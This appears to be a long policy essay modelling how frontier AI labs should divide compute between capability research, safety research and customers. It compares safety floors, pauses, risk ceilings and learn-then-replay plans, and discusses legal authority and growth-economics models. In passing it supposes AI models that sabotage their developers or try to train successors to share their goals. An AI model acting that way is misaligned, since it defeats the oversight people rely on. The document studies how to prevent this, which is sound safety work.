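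A schedule guarantees that a lab spends compute on safety but not that the research succeeds. A lab could give safety 25 percent of its compute for a year, fail to find a reliable way to detect sabotage, and still train its next model on time. A commitment about safeguards would hold that model back but would not provide compute to develop the missing safeguard. This matters little for security measures that engineers already know how to build, but much more for alignment, where Bengio and colleagues think researchers still need breakthroughs and may not achieve them in time.

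A schedule is easier to check than a safeguard, because auditors can count chip-hours but need expertise to judge a safeguard. Bengio and colleagues warn that tests can show a dangerous capability but cannot reliably rule one out. They call for policies that trigger automatically when AI reaches certain milestones, and for if-then commitments from companies until regulation is ready. But they keep both separate from the budget share, which stays at a third regardless of what the models can do.

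One rule could do both jobs. Suppose the reference lab follows the single-step schedule, so the safety floor rises from 5 to 25 of the lab's 100 units and capability research keeps 30. The lab may use those 30 units to train a stronger model only once outside assessors confirm that its monitoring catches, say, 95 percent of the sabotage attempts they plant as tests. Until then, those units go to serving customers or to safety research. If the safeguards keep working for a year after the assessors' confirmation, the floor starts to fall.

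The numbers here are invented, but the rule would provide compute for the research that its own condition requires and give capability teams a reason to want that research to succeed. Those teams would also have a strong reason to argue for an easier test, so the lab should not choose the assessors or the pass mark. Most of the 30 units would probably have to go to customers at first, since sending all of them to safety would give its researchers eleven times as much compute overnight. CAISI's guidelines could set out such a rule, since the Institute for Progress already wants them to cover both if-then commitments and the division of resources.

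### Whether the government could impose a floor

The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could already require companies to pace AI development, with almost no preparation. A commenter on its post objected that no statute authorizes this. Federal agencies have only the powers that Congress gives them, and no law mentions how AI companies divide their compute.

The commenter considered two laws that the government might try to stretch. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that one of them, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, does not allow the president to impose peacetime tariffs, and the commenter expected the courts to be just as sceptical of using it to control AI research. The other, the Defense Production Act, lets the government direct industrial production, but its purpose is to make factories produce more for national defense, whereas a floor would make data centers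 do less of some work. The government invoked that act in January 2024 to collect information from AI developers, as the Institute for Progress notes, but never completed a rule to make the reporting permanent.

Writing a new rule usually takes one to two years, and companies can then challenge it in court. If Congress had to pass a statute first, the commenter expected the whole process to take four to six years, which could easily be longer than the time until the Automated Coder arrives. Other readers replied that Congress has passed emergency laws within days, as it did after the attacks of September 2001, and that the government already influences AI releases without a specific law. So a president or Congress might act quickly in a crisis. But a floor has to last for months and survive lawsuits, and officials would still need auditors and procedures that did not exist when the crisis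 began.

The elections of November 2026 improved the prospects for legislation. Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). But a contested bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, so even if every Democrat supported a floor, it would need four Republican senators to pass. Overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, so it would also need Republican support, from eleven senators in total and up to 31 representatives. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks 60 votes are probably within reach for an AI bill, but that overriding a veto would be very hard at the current level of concern. He wants people to draft good legislation now, so that it is ready if a shocking incident changes the politics.

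The bills under discussion mostly concern powers other than setting how much research labor goes to safety. One would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Members of both parties support mandatory risk rules for frontier developers, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cautions that divided government makes the timing and scope of any law uncertain.

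A floor could begin without a federal mandate. The AI Futures Project thinks agreements between companies, or state enforcement, could be enough for some of its proposals. The Institute for Progress suggests that CAISI could contract with labs to subsidize compute for their alignment teams. Congress would have to fund the contracts but would not have to give CAISI power over chips the labs pay for themselves.

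Any of these arrangements would depend on auditors seeing how a lab uses its compute. Another commenter pointed out that METR's employee-level access at Anthropic is voluntary, so the company could withdraw it if an audit became inconvenient. Bank examiners have a legal right to inspect. According to Lau and colleagues, a revised version of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill on frontier AI, would add audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. If those audits covered compute records, regulators could measure labs' safety shares before any law set a minimum.

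## Economic models of when safety research should get its compute

The proposals so far set their safety shares by judgment, while economists have tried to derive the best timing from explicit assumptions about risk, research and the value of what customers give up. The most closely related work, Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, covers the period between the Automated Coder and top-expert-dominating AI. Gan finds that the safety share should usually be highest at the start of that period and fall afterwards. Older models of economic growth imply that the share should rise, and a few assumptions explain most of the difference.

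### How the model works

Gan imagines a regulator who decides how one lab divides its compute. At every moment the lab splits it three ways:

x + s + i = 1

Here x is the share for capability research, s is the safety share of all compute, and i is the share that serves customers (i for inference). K is the lab's total compute, which doubles every six months.

F measures capability. It runs from 0 at the Automated Coder to 1 at top-expert-dominating AI, and each month it grows by

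φ(F) × √(x × K)

The product x × K is the compute that capability research gets. φ(F) is the productivity of research done with the help of a model of capability F. Gan assumes it rises tenfold over the period, so progress accelerates. A lab at full speed takes about 15 of its 18 months to cover the first half of the distance and three to cover the second.

Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which grows each month by

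σ × [½ + ½ × √(s ÷ 5%)]

The parameter σ is the knowledge a lab gains in a month when its safety share is 5 percent. Half of that learning needs no dedicated compute, since a lab learns something just by studying the models it has deployed. The other half increases with compute, with diminishing returns. Compared with a 5 percent safety share, a 10 percent share speeds up learning by a fifth, and a 25 percent share by 62 percent.

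The hazard is the chance per month of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. A catastrophe here means that people permanently lose control of AI. The hazard is

[h(F) + k(F) × monthly growth in F] × e^(−S)

The term h(F) is the monthly risk of operating a model of capability F, which accumulates because each month gives the model more chances to act against its developers. The term k(F) is the risk of advancing to a stronger model, which depends on how far capability moves, not how long the move takes. A lab that slows down therefore faces more of the first risk and the same amount of the second. Safety knowledge, S, reduces both. Adding 0.69 to S halves every later hazard but does not reduce the risk the lab has already taken.

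H is the total hazard over the whole period, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). The regulator minimizes this chance within two limits. No capability may arrive more than 12 months late, in case a rival overtakes the lab, and customers may lose only a fixed fraction of the services they would have received during the 18 months at full speed. Gan mostly sets this fraction at 11.5 percent, or about two months of average service. He measures services by the square root of customers' compute times model quality, so losing a unit of compute reduces services more when customers have less compute left.

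### The judgments behind the numbers

The baseline is the reference lab, with its shares of 50, 5 and 45 percent. The 18 months it takes at full speed and its 75 percent chance of catastrophe come from the AI Futures Project's worked example. Gan says his results show what those judgments imply and are not estimates. He also runs the model with a 25 percent chance of catastrophe. He adds his own assumptions that half the hazard comes from operating models and half from advancing them, and that three quarters of it falls in the second half of the capability range, which the lab crosses in the last three months.

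The value for safety productivity, σ, also rests on a judgment. The AI Futures Project thought the risk would fall to 40 percent under rules that made labs show their work was safe. Gan treats this as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start and sets σ to match, at 0.086 a month. That value is optimistic, since it implies that a lab with an ordinary 5 percent safety share would learn enough in a year to cut every later hazard by 64 percent, and that half of the learning would require no compute. If the pause lowered the risk only to 50 percent, the best schedule that takes compute only from customers would leave the risk at 58 percent instead of 51.

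### Who should pay

With the 11.5 percent service budget, the lab can raise a constant safety share from 5 to about 15 percent by taking compute only from customers, which cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 58 percent. Letting the share change at twelve points along the capability range cuts the chance to 51 percent. If the chance starts at 25 percent instead, the same varying schedule cuts it to 14 percent. In both cases, the varying schedule removes just under half of the cumulative hazard H.

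Taking compute for safety research from capability research, rather than from customers, has the added benefit of slowing progress, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each dangerous level. At the allocation where Gan compares the two sources, a percentage point taken from capability research reduces hazard 25 percent more than a point taken from customers. It also delays top-expert-dominating AI by about three days. Customers then wait longer for better models and for the compute that capability research will free up when the period ends.

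The loss from that second delay depends on how much of the freed compute customers can use. In the baseline, taking the extra safety compute from customers loses less than taking it from capability research if customers would have more than 63.5 percent of the lab's compute after the period ends, and loses more if they would have less. If the lab could hand over all the freed compute, customers would have 95 percent, so the extra safety compute should come from them. If its training clusters were useless for serving customers, customers would have 45 percent, so capability research should give up compute as well.

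The break-even point depends on several assumptions. It passes 95 percent when the regulator lets customers lose more than about 30 percent of their services, because each further unit of compute is by then worth so much to them. If capability research initially takes up more than 64 percent of compute, it is the better source of safety compute however much customers can use, since a one-point cut then slows it less. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, and from this Gan concludes that extra safety compute there should come from slowing capability work. However, that 73 percent includes free users and internal use, so the research share could be below 64 percent.

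With a small service budget, though, timing matters much more than the source. Varying the share over time improves the customer-funded result by 6.7 percentage points over a constant share, while also allowing cuts to capability research adds at most 0.9 points. Larger cuts to capability research amount to a slowdown, which raises separate questions about pausing.

### Why early safety compute is worth more

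The best twelve-step rule that takes compute only from customers starts with more than a third of the lab's compute in safety research, then lowers the share at each step until it is back to 5 percent halfway through the capability range. If the lab may change the share only once, the best rule holds it at 26 percent for the first 30 percent of the capability range, then drops it to 5 percent. The high share lasts twelve months under the single-switch rule and about fifteen under the twelve-step rule.

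The main reason to give safety research compute early is that early knowledge protects against everything that follows. Customers also lose less when they give up compute early, because the lab has fewer chips then and its models are weaker. Learning in Gan's baseline depends on safety's share of compute, so a quarter of the lab's small early pool teaches researchers as much as a quarter of the final pool, which is eight times larger.

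Suppose two schedules each reduce customers' services by 11.5 percent. The early schedule gives safety 26 percent of compute for the first twelve months and 5 percent for the last six. The late schedule gives it 5 percent for the first twelve months and 21 percent for the last six. The late schedule's peak safety share is lower, even though it lasts half as long, because customers get 57 percent of the period's services in the last six months.

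The early schedule adds 0.055 a month to the stock of safety knowledge, beyond what the lab would have learned anyway. After twelve months this totals 0.66, which cuts all later hazard by 48 percent. The late schedule adds 0.046 a month. It has cut the hazard by only 13 percent by month 15, when most of the hazard is still to come, and by 24 percent by month 18. The early schedule ends with a 52 percent chance of catastrophe and the late one with 69 percent, although they use nearly the same number of chip-months on safety.

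Now suppose that at month 12 AI systems suddenly become good at safety research, so that a month of it produces five times as much knowledge, while the risk with no extra safety compute stays at 75 percent. The early schedule still leaves a 52 percent chance of catastrophe, because it has already spent its extra compute. The late schedule now adds 1.35 to the stock by the end, which cuts the final hazard by 74 percent and lowers the chance of catastrophe to 46 percent. With a threefold jump, the late schedule would leave a 57 percent chance, which is worse than the early schedule's 52 percent. The two schedules break even at a jump of about fourfold.

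### When the safety share should rise

Gan gives a general condition. Along the best path, safety compute should rise relative to customers' compute only when

growth in σ > λ/A + (G/2 − r) + (μ/2) × growth in F

Each term is a monthly rate. The left side is how fast the productivity of safety research grows. On the right, λ is the current hazard and A is all the hazard still ahead, so λ/A is the fraction of the remaining hazard that the lab faces this month. G is the growth rate of compute and r is the discount rate. Together they make a fixed share of compute 5.5 percent more valuable to customers every month. The last term is the gain from better models, where μ is how much quality improves as capability rises.

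In the baseline σ never grows, so the left side is zero and the condition always fails. At full speed the right side totals about 7 percent a month at the start and 26 percent by month 15. Gan shows that if σ rises smoothly with capability, it must more than triple over the period for the condition to hold at any date. On the full-speed path, his formula would require roughly a sixteenfold rise.

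This weakens the informal argument for waiting until AI can do the work. In the baseline, stronger models make capability research ten times as productive but don't speed up safety research, which seems too pessimistic about how much AI can help with safety research. But even if safety research gained the same tenfold speedup smoothly, the formula would still put safety compute early. Waiting could be better only if AI suddenly became much more useful for safety research, or if early findings went out of date. Gan tries a version in which the earliest knowledge has lost half its protective value by the end. A reversal becomes possible only when he combines this with a threefold rise in productivity.

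The model starts at the Automated Coder, so it gives a lab no guidance on what to do before then. The rise from 5 to 26 percent at that milestone is steep, so front-loading fits a schedule that takes a single step at the trigger but fits a gradual rise badly. The table compares several schedules in which all of the extra safety compute is taken from serving customers. Gan reports the results of 75, 58 and 52 percent, and the rest are calculated from his equations.

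| Safety share after the Automated Coder | Services customers lose | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 5% throughout | None | 75% |
| 5% for 12 months, then 21% | 11.5% | 69% |
| 15% throughout | 11.5% | 58% |
| 26% for 12 months, then 5% | 11.5% | 52% |
| Even rise from 5% to 25% over 12 months, then 25% | 21% | 55% |
| 22% throughout | 21% | 49% |
| 25% throughout | 25% | 46% |

The gradual rise costs customers nearly twice as much as the schedule that starts at 26 percent and drops, and it leaves a higher risk, but a lab could actually carry it out. Gan assumes that safety researchers can make good use of five times as much compute from the first day. A lab that needed six months to prepare would lose much of the benefit of the early increase.

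### Models in which the share rises with wealth

The opposite result comes from work on economic growth in general. Jones (2013), in *Life and Growth*, a paper that appeared in its final form in 2016, begins with a game of Russian roulette. Research usually makes people richer by some fraction g, but with a small probability π it kills them. Playing is worthwhile as long as

g > π/(1 − π) × V

where V is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Suppose research raises consumption by 2 percent and carries a 0.1 percent chance of death. People should then keep going until V reaches about 20.

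V rises as people get richer if the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough. Economists use γ to measure how quickly it falls. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, and when γ is higher, each doubling adds less than the one before. If γ is 2 and V is 4 today, V reaches 20 once people are about 4.2 times richer, at which point they should stop doing risky research.

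In Jones's fuller model, scientists work either on things people consume or on things that save lives. As life-saving technology improves, there are fewer deaths left to prevent, but each life is worth more to a richer society. If the value of a life rises faster than deaths fall, the share of scientists who work on saving lives climbs toward 100 percent. If it rises more slowly, that share shrinks toward zero. Jones thinks the evidence favors the first case. Health's share of US research spending rose from about 7 percent in 1960 to about 25 percent in 2007, though he warns that there could be other explanations.

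Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, applied this to dangers that could end civilization. His yearly hazard is

constant × C^a ÷ H^b

where C is the world's total consumption, H is the total amount of safety goods, such as pollution controls or laboratory protection, and a and b measure how strongly each affects the danger. In his illustration a is 0.4 and b is 0.3, so if consumption and safety both double, the hazard rises by 7 percent. A society that kept a constant share of its resources in safety would face more danger every year without limit. If γ is above 1, people who are getting richer move workers into safety, and later scientists too, fast enough for the hazard to peak and then fall toward zero. If a is too much larger than b, catastrophe is certain in the end whatever share goes to safety.

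Aschenbrenner found no good data on safety spending, and he chose his numbers to illustrate the pattern, which unfolds over centuries. A later version, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), adds that stagnation is not safe once dangerous technology exists. Faster growth can then lower total risk, partly because a wealthier planner is willing to pay more for safety.

### Which assumptions make the difference

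The most important difference is how the models value what people give up. In the growth models, consumption matters less as people get richer, so giving some up for safety becomes a smaller sacrifice. Gan's service budget gives a unit of service the same weight on every date, and his square root is a mild form of diminishing returns, equivalent to a γ of 0.5. He also gives a formula for other values of γ. If capability research keeps its 50 percent and γ is 1.5, as in Aschenbrenner's illustration, the safety share should rise for roughly the first fifteen months and fall only near the end. If γ is 1, it should fall slowly at first and faster later.

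People who agree about every danger in the model could still want schedules that run in opposite directions if they disagree about how much customers would miss the compute. There is little evidence on this. Gan cites research that found short-run price elasticities of demand for language-model output just above one, meaning that a 1 percent price cut raises use by slightly more than 1 percent. Under his pricing assumption, that implies a γ close to 1, near the border between the two cases. Customers may respond more strongly to prices in the long run, which would favor early spending.

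The models also differ on when the danger ends. In Gan's baseline, it ends when top-expert-dominating AI arrives, so each passing month leaves less hazard for new knowledge to reduce. The growth models have no such end date. Letting some danger continue past that date slows the decline in the safety share but doesn't reverse it unless something else changes.

It matters less whether learning depends on safety's share of compute or on the amount. In the growth models, discoveries depend on the number of scientists, so a growing society learns faster even at a constant share. When Gan lets the compute-driven part of safety learning grow with the square root of the lab's total compute, the growth of compute no longer favors either early or late spending, but the other forces still favor early spending. In the worked example, with the risk of the flat schedule still at 75 percent, the risk would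 be 43 percent under the early schedule and 60 percent under the late one.

All these models assume a single decision-maker who weighs everyone's losses. An objection in the forum thread *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* is that real decisions aren't made this way. Even the largest countries get only a small share of the benefits of lower risk, politicians care more about their terms of office, and conflict between countries drives much of the danger. On this view, getting richer won't reduce risk unless someone solves those problems. The objection applies equally to Gan's model, where the lab has no interests of its own and obeys the regulator.

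### Committing before anyone knows how well safety research works

A regulator has to choose a rule before learning whether σ is 0.086. Gan tests the effect of this uncertainty with 13 scenarios. For example, safety research might be a quarter as productive as in the baseline, or the danger might continue after the period ends. He looks for the constant shares that minimize the largest shortfall from what a regulator who knew the true scenario could have achieved with constant shares.

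In the ten scenarios where safety work does not also advance capabilities, the shortfall is tiny, at most 0.15 percentage points with the 11.5 percent service budget. Here the productivity of safety research does not affect when new capabilities arrive or how much customers lose, so the regulator knows in advance which shares fit the budget. Among those, roughly the same shares are best in every scenario.

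Spillover from safety work into capabilities changes this. Gan assumes that a unit of safety compute speeds up capabilities as much as a fifth of a unit of capability research, the same ratio as in the AI Futures Project's example of the two floors. With a safety share of 14.5 percent, capability research then runs about 2 percent faster than at full speed. Customers get better models sooner and lose less than the regulator planned for. A regulator who had known this could have spent the difference on more safety research, and one who didn't loses up to 5.9 points when customers can use all the freed compute. A regulator choosing a constant share therefore gains more from learning whether safety work spills over than from learning whether it is productive.

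The risk can be high even when the shortfall is small. If safety research is a quarter as productive as in the baseline, the chosen rule leaves a 97 percent chance of catastrophe, and even a regulator who had known this could not have lowered it with any feasible constant share. Gan also runs this test only on constant shares. A front-loaded schedule uses most of its extra compute in the months when the regulator knows least about whether the research is working, and Gan does not calculate how much harm this does.

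## Moving research labor to safety compared with pausing

Most of the schedules so far let capability research continue while safety research gets more compute. The main alternative is to stop capability research temporarily. But people use "pause" for several different rules, and the lab's risk depends heavily on what it does with the compute a pause frees.

### Six rules for one lab

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan compares six rules using the same reference lab. The lab usually divides its compute 50, 5 and 45 percent, and the table shows the division under each rule.

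| Rule | Capability research | Safety research | Customers | What auditors must check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause, all compute to customers | 0% | 0% | 100% | That no compute trains or improves models |
| Pause with safety | 0% | 55% | 45% | That capability research has stopped and the freed compute does safety research |
| Compute floors | 7.7% | 25% | 67.3% | How the lab classifies its compute, and what it publishes |
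| Safety floor | 50% | 25% | 25% | How the lab classifies its compute, and what it publishes |
| Lag on research models | 50% | 5% | 45% | Which model does capability research |
| Risk ceiling | 50%, less once the ceiling binds | 5%, more once the ceiling binds | 45% | The danger itself, as outside assessors estimate it |

The AI Futures Project proposes a pause in which the lab sends all its compute to outside customers. Any chips that customers don't need would have to sit idle. The lab could get around the pause a little by generating and storing training data beforehand, and its human researchers could still find ways to run existing models more cheaply.

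A pause with safety moves compute from capability research to safety research, so customers notice no immediate change. In Gan's model, safety knowledge then grows 2.16 times as fast as usual, compared with half as fast when all compute serves customers.

A safety floor takes compute only from customers, so it causes no delay. A risk ceiling changes nothing until the monthly chance of catastrophe reaches a limit. The lab then slows down just enough to stay under the limit and gives the freed compute to safety research. Gan sets the limit at about 4.8 percent per month for three companies together. A lab at full speed would exceed it from month 13.

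### When half a lab's resources count as a pause

Some AI safety researchers use "a one-year pause" loosely to mean any plan that devotes a year's worth of a lab's resources to safety. The lab could stop all other work for a year, or it could give safety half of its compute and staff for two years, around the time AI fully automates AI research. These researchers reason that capability research at half strength takes two years to make one year's progress, so the lab ends up a year behind where it would otherwise be.

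That holds only if research speed is proportional to compute. If speed rises with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, half the compute gives 71 percent of the speed, and halving the speed requires cutting capability research to a quarter of its compute. If the reference lab splits its research compute evenly between capability and safety, with 27.5 percent of all compute for each, top-expert-dominating AI arrives about three and a half months late, before the two years are over.

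The delay also depends on whose compute the lab moves to safety. If safety gets half of all compute and the increase comes entirely from customers, they are left with none, capability research keeps its 50 percent, and there is no delay. If the increase comes entirely from capability research, that research is left with 5 percent, and the delay is about nine months if the lab returns to normal after two years. So "half for two years" could mean a delay of anywhere from zero to about nine months.

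Even a real pause can delay later milestones by less time than it lasts. If the reference lab stops capabilities research for the first twelve months and then resumes spending half its compute on it, its total compute has quadrupled in the meantime, so it reaches top-expert-dominating AI only 5.2 months late. Milestones just after the pause do arrive a full year late, which matters if a rival is close behind.

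The danger also differs, because a paused lab keeps running the model it already has. A lab that continues at reduced speed keeps building stronger models and may be running a very dangerous one by the end of the two years.

### Learning first, then repeating the path

The growth of compute makes another plan possible, which Gan calls learn-then-replay. For the first year after the Automated Coder, the lab puts all its compute into safety research and doesn't advance capabilities. It then follows the path it would have taken at full speed, exactly a year late.

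Repeating the path a year later takes a smaller share of the lab's compute, because each stage needs only as much research compute as it would have at full speed. At full speed, the reference lab would have begun with 50 of its 100 units on capabilities. A year later it has 400 units, so the same 50 units are one eighth of its compute instead of one half. The share stays at one eighth for the rest of the path because the lab's total compute grows at the same rate as the research compute each stage needs.

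| Month | All compute | Capability research | Safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 12 | 400 | 50 | 350 |
| 18 | 800 | 100 | 700 |
| 30 | 3,200 | 400 | 2,800 |

If compute doubled once a year instead of every six months, the repeated path would take a quarter of it.

Gan uses this plan to test whether a regulator could promise both a risk ceiling and a deadline. With the same 12-month limit on delay, the lab has 18 + 12 = 30 months. Without any safety knowledge, running the final model would carry a catastrophe rate of 2.82 a month, or about a 94 percent chance of catastrophe in a single month. The rate is about 57 times the ceiling of 0.0492 a month, so safety research has to halve it about 5.8 times to reach the ceiling.

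If safety research is as productive as the baseline assumes and the lab uses all its compute for it, each halving takes about 2.9 months, and the lab needs at least about 17 months of learning. That fits into 30 months, but if safety research were less than about 57 percent (17/30) as productive as the baseline, no plan could meet both promises.

A lab also has to build the models, so 57 percent is a minimum that a real plan may not reach. Learn-then-replay with all spare compute on safety works if productivity is at least 69 percent of baseline. Whether any plan works between 57 and 69 percent is unknown. At 69 percent, the chance of catastrophe under learn-then-replay is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed. This comparison understates the benefit, because the 75 percent figure assumes baseline productivity, at which the chance under learn-then-replay would be only 2 percent.

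Customers lose 13 percent of the services they would have received over five years. The loss looks small because compute grows so fast that five years of services at full speed are worth nearly fourteen times as much as the first two years of services. Customers receive nothing until month 30, so they lose all the services they would have received in the first two years.

If the regulator could rule out safety research being less productive than the baseline, a version that takes less from customers would be enough. The lab would learn for 7.5 months and then give 21 percent of compute to capability research, 40 percent to safety and 39 percent to customers. Customers would lose 4.1 percent of services over five years, though still about half in the first two years, and the chance of catastrophe would be 8 percent. Evidence about how well safety research works would therefore be very valuable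 to customers.

The plan is more useful as a test of what is possible than as a proposal a lab could follow. It assumes that compute doubles every six months while the lab earns nothing from customers for two and a half years, but labs need that revenue or investors' money to buy chips. Safety researchers would have to use twenty times their usual compute from the first day. If half of what they learned became useless as models grew stronger, the plan would need safety research to be slightly more productive than the baseline.

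Another problem is that safety work spills over into capabilities. At the one-fifth ratio that the AI Futures Project assumes, a lab that spent a year with all its compute on safety would still advance capabilities at about 63 percent of full speed.

### Fixed dates or fixed danger

In Gan's model, top-expert-dominating AI arrives in month 30 under compute floors however well safety research works, because the speed of capability research depends on compute and the current model, not on safety knowledge. Pauses, lags and safety floors also fix the dates, though the risk still varies. If safety research did nothing, the floors would raise the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 80 percent, because the lab would spend more months running dangerous models without learning how to make them safer.

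A ceiling fixes the level of danger, so the length of the delay depends on how productive safety research is. The same ceiling delays the lab by 12 months if safety research is as productive as the baseline, 25 months if it is half as productive and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. A rival that needed a year to catch up would overtake the lab long before a 52-month delay ended.

The monthly ceiling doesn't limit the total risk, since even a low monthly risk adds up over many months. A lab that stayed at the ceiling for 30 months would face a 77 percent chance of catastrophe, slightly more than if it had gone at full speed.

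The next table shows the chance of catastrophe under each rule. Gan adjusts each rule so that the largest delay to any milestone is 12 months, except for the safety floor, which causes no delay. In the last column, safety learning speeds up as the lab's total compute grows, instead of depending only on safety's share. Without any rule, the chance is 75 percent in every column.

| Rule | Baseline | Safety research a quarter as productive | Safety learning grows with compute |
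|---|---|---|---|
| Compute floors | 16% | 60% | 4% |
| Pause with safety | 20% | 54% | 7% |
| Safety floor | 46% | 68% | 31% |
| Pause, all compute to customers | 63% | 69% | 58% |
| Risk ceiling | 65% | over 99% | 1% |
| Lag on research models | 68% | 87% | 39% |

In these results, moving compute to safety research lowers risk more than pausing alone. A one-year pause lowers risk by 12 points if all compute goes to serving customers, and by 55 if the freed compute goes to safety research. Compute floors do slightly better at baseline productivity. If safety research is a quarter as productive, however, the pause with safety research leaves less risk than the floors, so it would be the safer choice for anyone who doubts the research will work well.

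Results vary most under the risk ceiling. It slows the lab only near the end, so the lab runs a dangerous model for longer, and whether that helps depends on how much the lab learns in those months. These results cover only one simple way of obeying a ceiling. At baseline productivity, the lab could stay under the same ceiling with learn-then-replay and face only a 2 percent chance of catastrophe.

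### Where the extra time falls

The AI Futures Project criticizes its own floors because, when a lab holds capability research to a constant share of compute, most of the extra time comes at fairly low capability levels. It wants the extra time later, when moving too fast is most dangerous and the AIs are clever enough to help with alignment and governance. It thinks the lag on research models has a similar weakness.

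Gan's equations show how strong this effect can be. If capability research gets 5 percent of compute, as in the group's example, the first half of the capability range takes 29 months instead of 15 and the second half takes 4 instead of 3, so 14 of the 15 months of delay fall in the less dangerous half.

A rising safety share seems to answer the criticism. The lab could run at full speed until it was halfway through the range, then move to the floors. The table compares that schedule with others, using the same equations and ignoring spillover. One alternative holds capability research at 22 percent throughout, which causes the same overall delay as switching halfway.

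| Shares for capabilities / safety / customers | Months in first half | Months in second half | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 5 / 45 throughout (full speed) | 15 | 3 | 75% |
| 5 / 25 / 70 throughout | 29 | 4 | 12% |
| 22 / 25 / 53 throughout | 20 | 3 | 31% |
| 50 / 5 / 45, then 5 / 25 / 70 from halfway | 15 | 8 | 75% |

The late step adds five months at high capability levels, where the AI Futures Project wants the extra time, while the constant floors add one. But the risk is no lower than at full speed. The lab learns more about safety in those months, but it also runs some very dangerous models for longer, and the two effects roughly cancel out. The constant floors do better because the lab has already built up safety knowledge before the dangerous stretch begins.

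In this model, slowing down late doesn't help, even if safety research gets its compute early. The safety floor, which never slows the lab down, leaves a 46 percent chance of catastrophe. If the lab also cut capability research to 5 percent from the halfway point and gave the freed compute to customers, the chance would rise to about 49 percent.

The group's case depends on safety research being worth much more when AIs are more capable, which the baseline leaves out. If safety research became five times as productive at the halfway point, the late step would leave a risk of about 42 percent instead of 75. The schedule that gives capability research 22 percent throughout would leave a risk of about 24 percent, because it benefits from the same jump and builds up safety knowledge earlier. A lab would have reason to prefer the late step only if the jump were larger still, if it had reason to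 think early knowledge would go out of date, or if its customers badly needed the early compute.

Gan reaches a similar result on when to start a 12-month pause with safety research. If the lab repeats its full-speed path afterwards, the best time is immediately, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 15 percent. Tripling the productivity of safety research over the period doesn't change the best time, and losing half of early knowledge moves it only to about month two. With both changes, it moves to month nine, and the chance of catastrophe is 27 percent instead of 30. The lab has covered less than a fifth of the capability range by then, so this is still early in the sense that matters to the group.

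With compute fixed, a short pause raises the risk if it comes too late. If all compute serves customers, the cutoff is month 14.8, and if the freed compute goes to safety, it is month 16.7. By then, little danger remains for new knowledge to reduce, and the lab is already running a dangerous model. A late pause looks better if danger continues after top-expert-dominating AI arrives, because knowledge gained at the end also reduces that later danger.

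Adjusting the floors to measured capabilities could produce a rising share of compute for safety, but the AI Futures Project prefers a well-run risk ceiling because it can make a lab respond to events. Suppose a lab catches a model trying to train its successor to share its goals. Giving safety a larger share might help, but the lab should withdraw the model and wait until it has a remedy. Under a risk ceiling, the assessors would sharply raise their risk estimate and the lab would have to act, while a required share of compute would stay the same.

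### The case for stopping capability research

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but is writing only for himself, expects AI systems to do much of the work on alignment. He still thinks the amount of time they have matters a great deal. A pause also allows more time for serial research, which extra labor can't speed up. He argues that anyone who accepts that humanity might need to slow AI down to survive, but refuses to do so, is in effect planning to die in the scenarios where slowing down is necessary.

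In Gan's model, each advance to a stronger AI system carries a risk that slowing down alone doesn't remove. A pause postpones that risk until the pause ends. A lab that moves labor to safety without pausing keeps taking these risks and relies on safety research to keep ahead of them.

Spillover from safety research to capabilities makes the argument stronger. With the ratio the AI Futures Project assumes, a lab that paused capability research and put the freed compute into safety would still advance its capabilities at about 46 percent of full speed. Capabilities would stop advancing only if the lab kept the safety research from improving its models, or used the compute to serve customers instead.

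A pause is also easier to check than a safety share. During a full pause, any frontier training run is a violation, whereas under a safety floor an auditor would have to decide what the run was for. But the pause that is easiest to check, in which all compute goes to customers, lowers the risk least. Allowing safety research during a pause brings back the problem of telling it apart from capabilities research, though the AI Futures Project would still include it if it could.

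One compromise would be to start with the simple pause and allow safety research to resume as auditors learn to check it. The group's plan to use the simple pause as a stopgap is close to this.

### How long a pause can last

A lab that pauses alone can pause only for as long as its lead lasts. The AI Futures Project puts the US lead over China at about four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American labs stopped, because much of its progress comes from copying American models and methods. Gan's 12-month deadline comes from that one-year estimate.

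An international agreement could last longer, but algorithms would keep improving. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's compute would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would take about four and a half. A pause might slow this progress by leaving researchers less compute for experiments, while automated research might speed it up. Carlsmith thinks that controls on compute could hold back dangerous systems for at least a few years, and that those would be the most valuable years for alignment research. He doubts that a pause could last for decades.

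Compute also piles up during a pause. The AI Futures Project warns that chips left unused for capabilities could lead to a very fast takeoff once an international agreement collapsed. In Gan's model, the faster progress after an early pause slightly lowers the risk, even if safety research has no effect, because the lab spends less time at each dangerous level. Gan assumes that moving faster does not make each advance more dangerous. If it did, the faster progress could raise the risk.

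Delay does harm even if everyone cooperates, because people keep dying and other threats to civilization remain. Carlsmith discusses an argument by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that, for people alive today, even an ideal slowdown should last a few years at most. Carlsmith, who gives more weight to future generations, estimates that about 0.75 percent of people die each year and that the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from other causes is about 0.1 percent. Waiting would then be worthwhile if it lowered the risk from misaligned AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage point a year. On the AI Futures Project's assumptions, the first month of a pause at the Automated Coder milestone would lower that risk by about 3 points.

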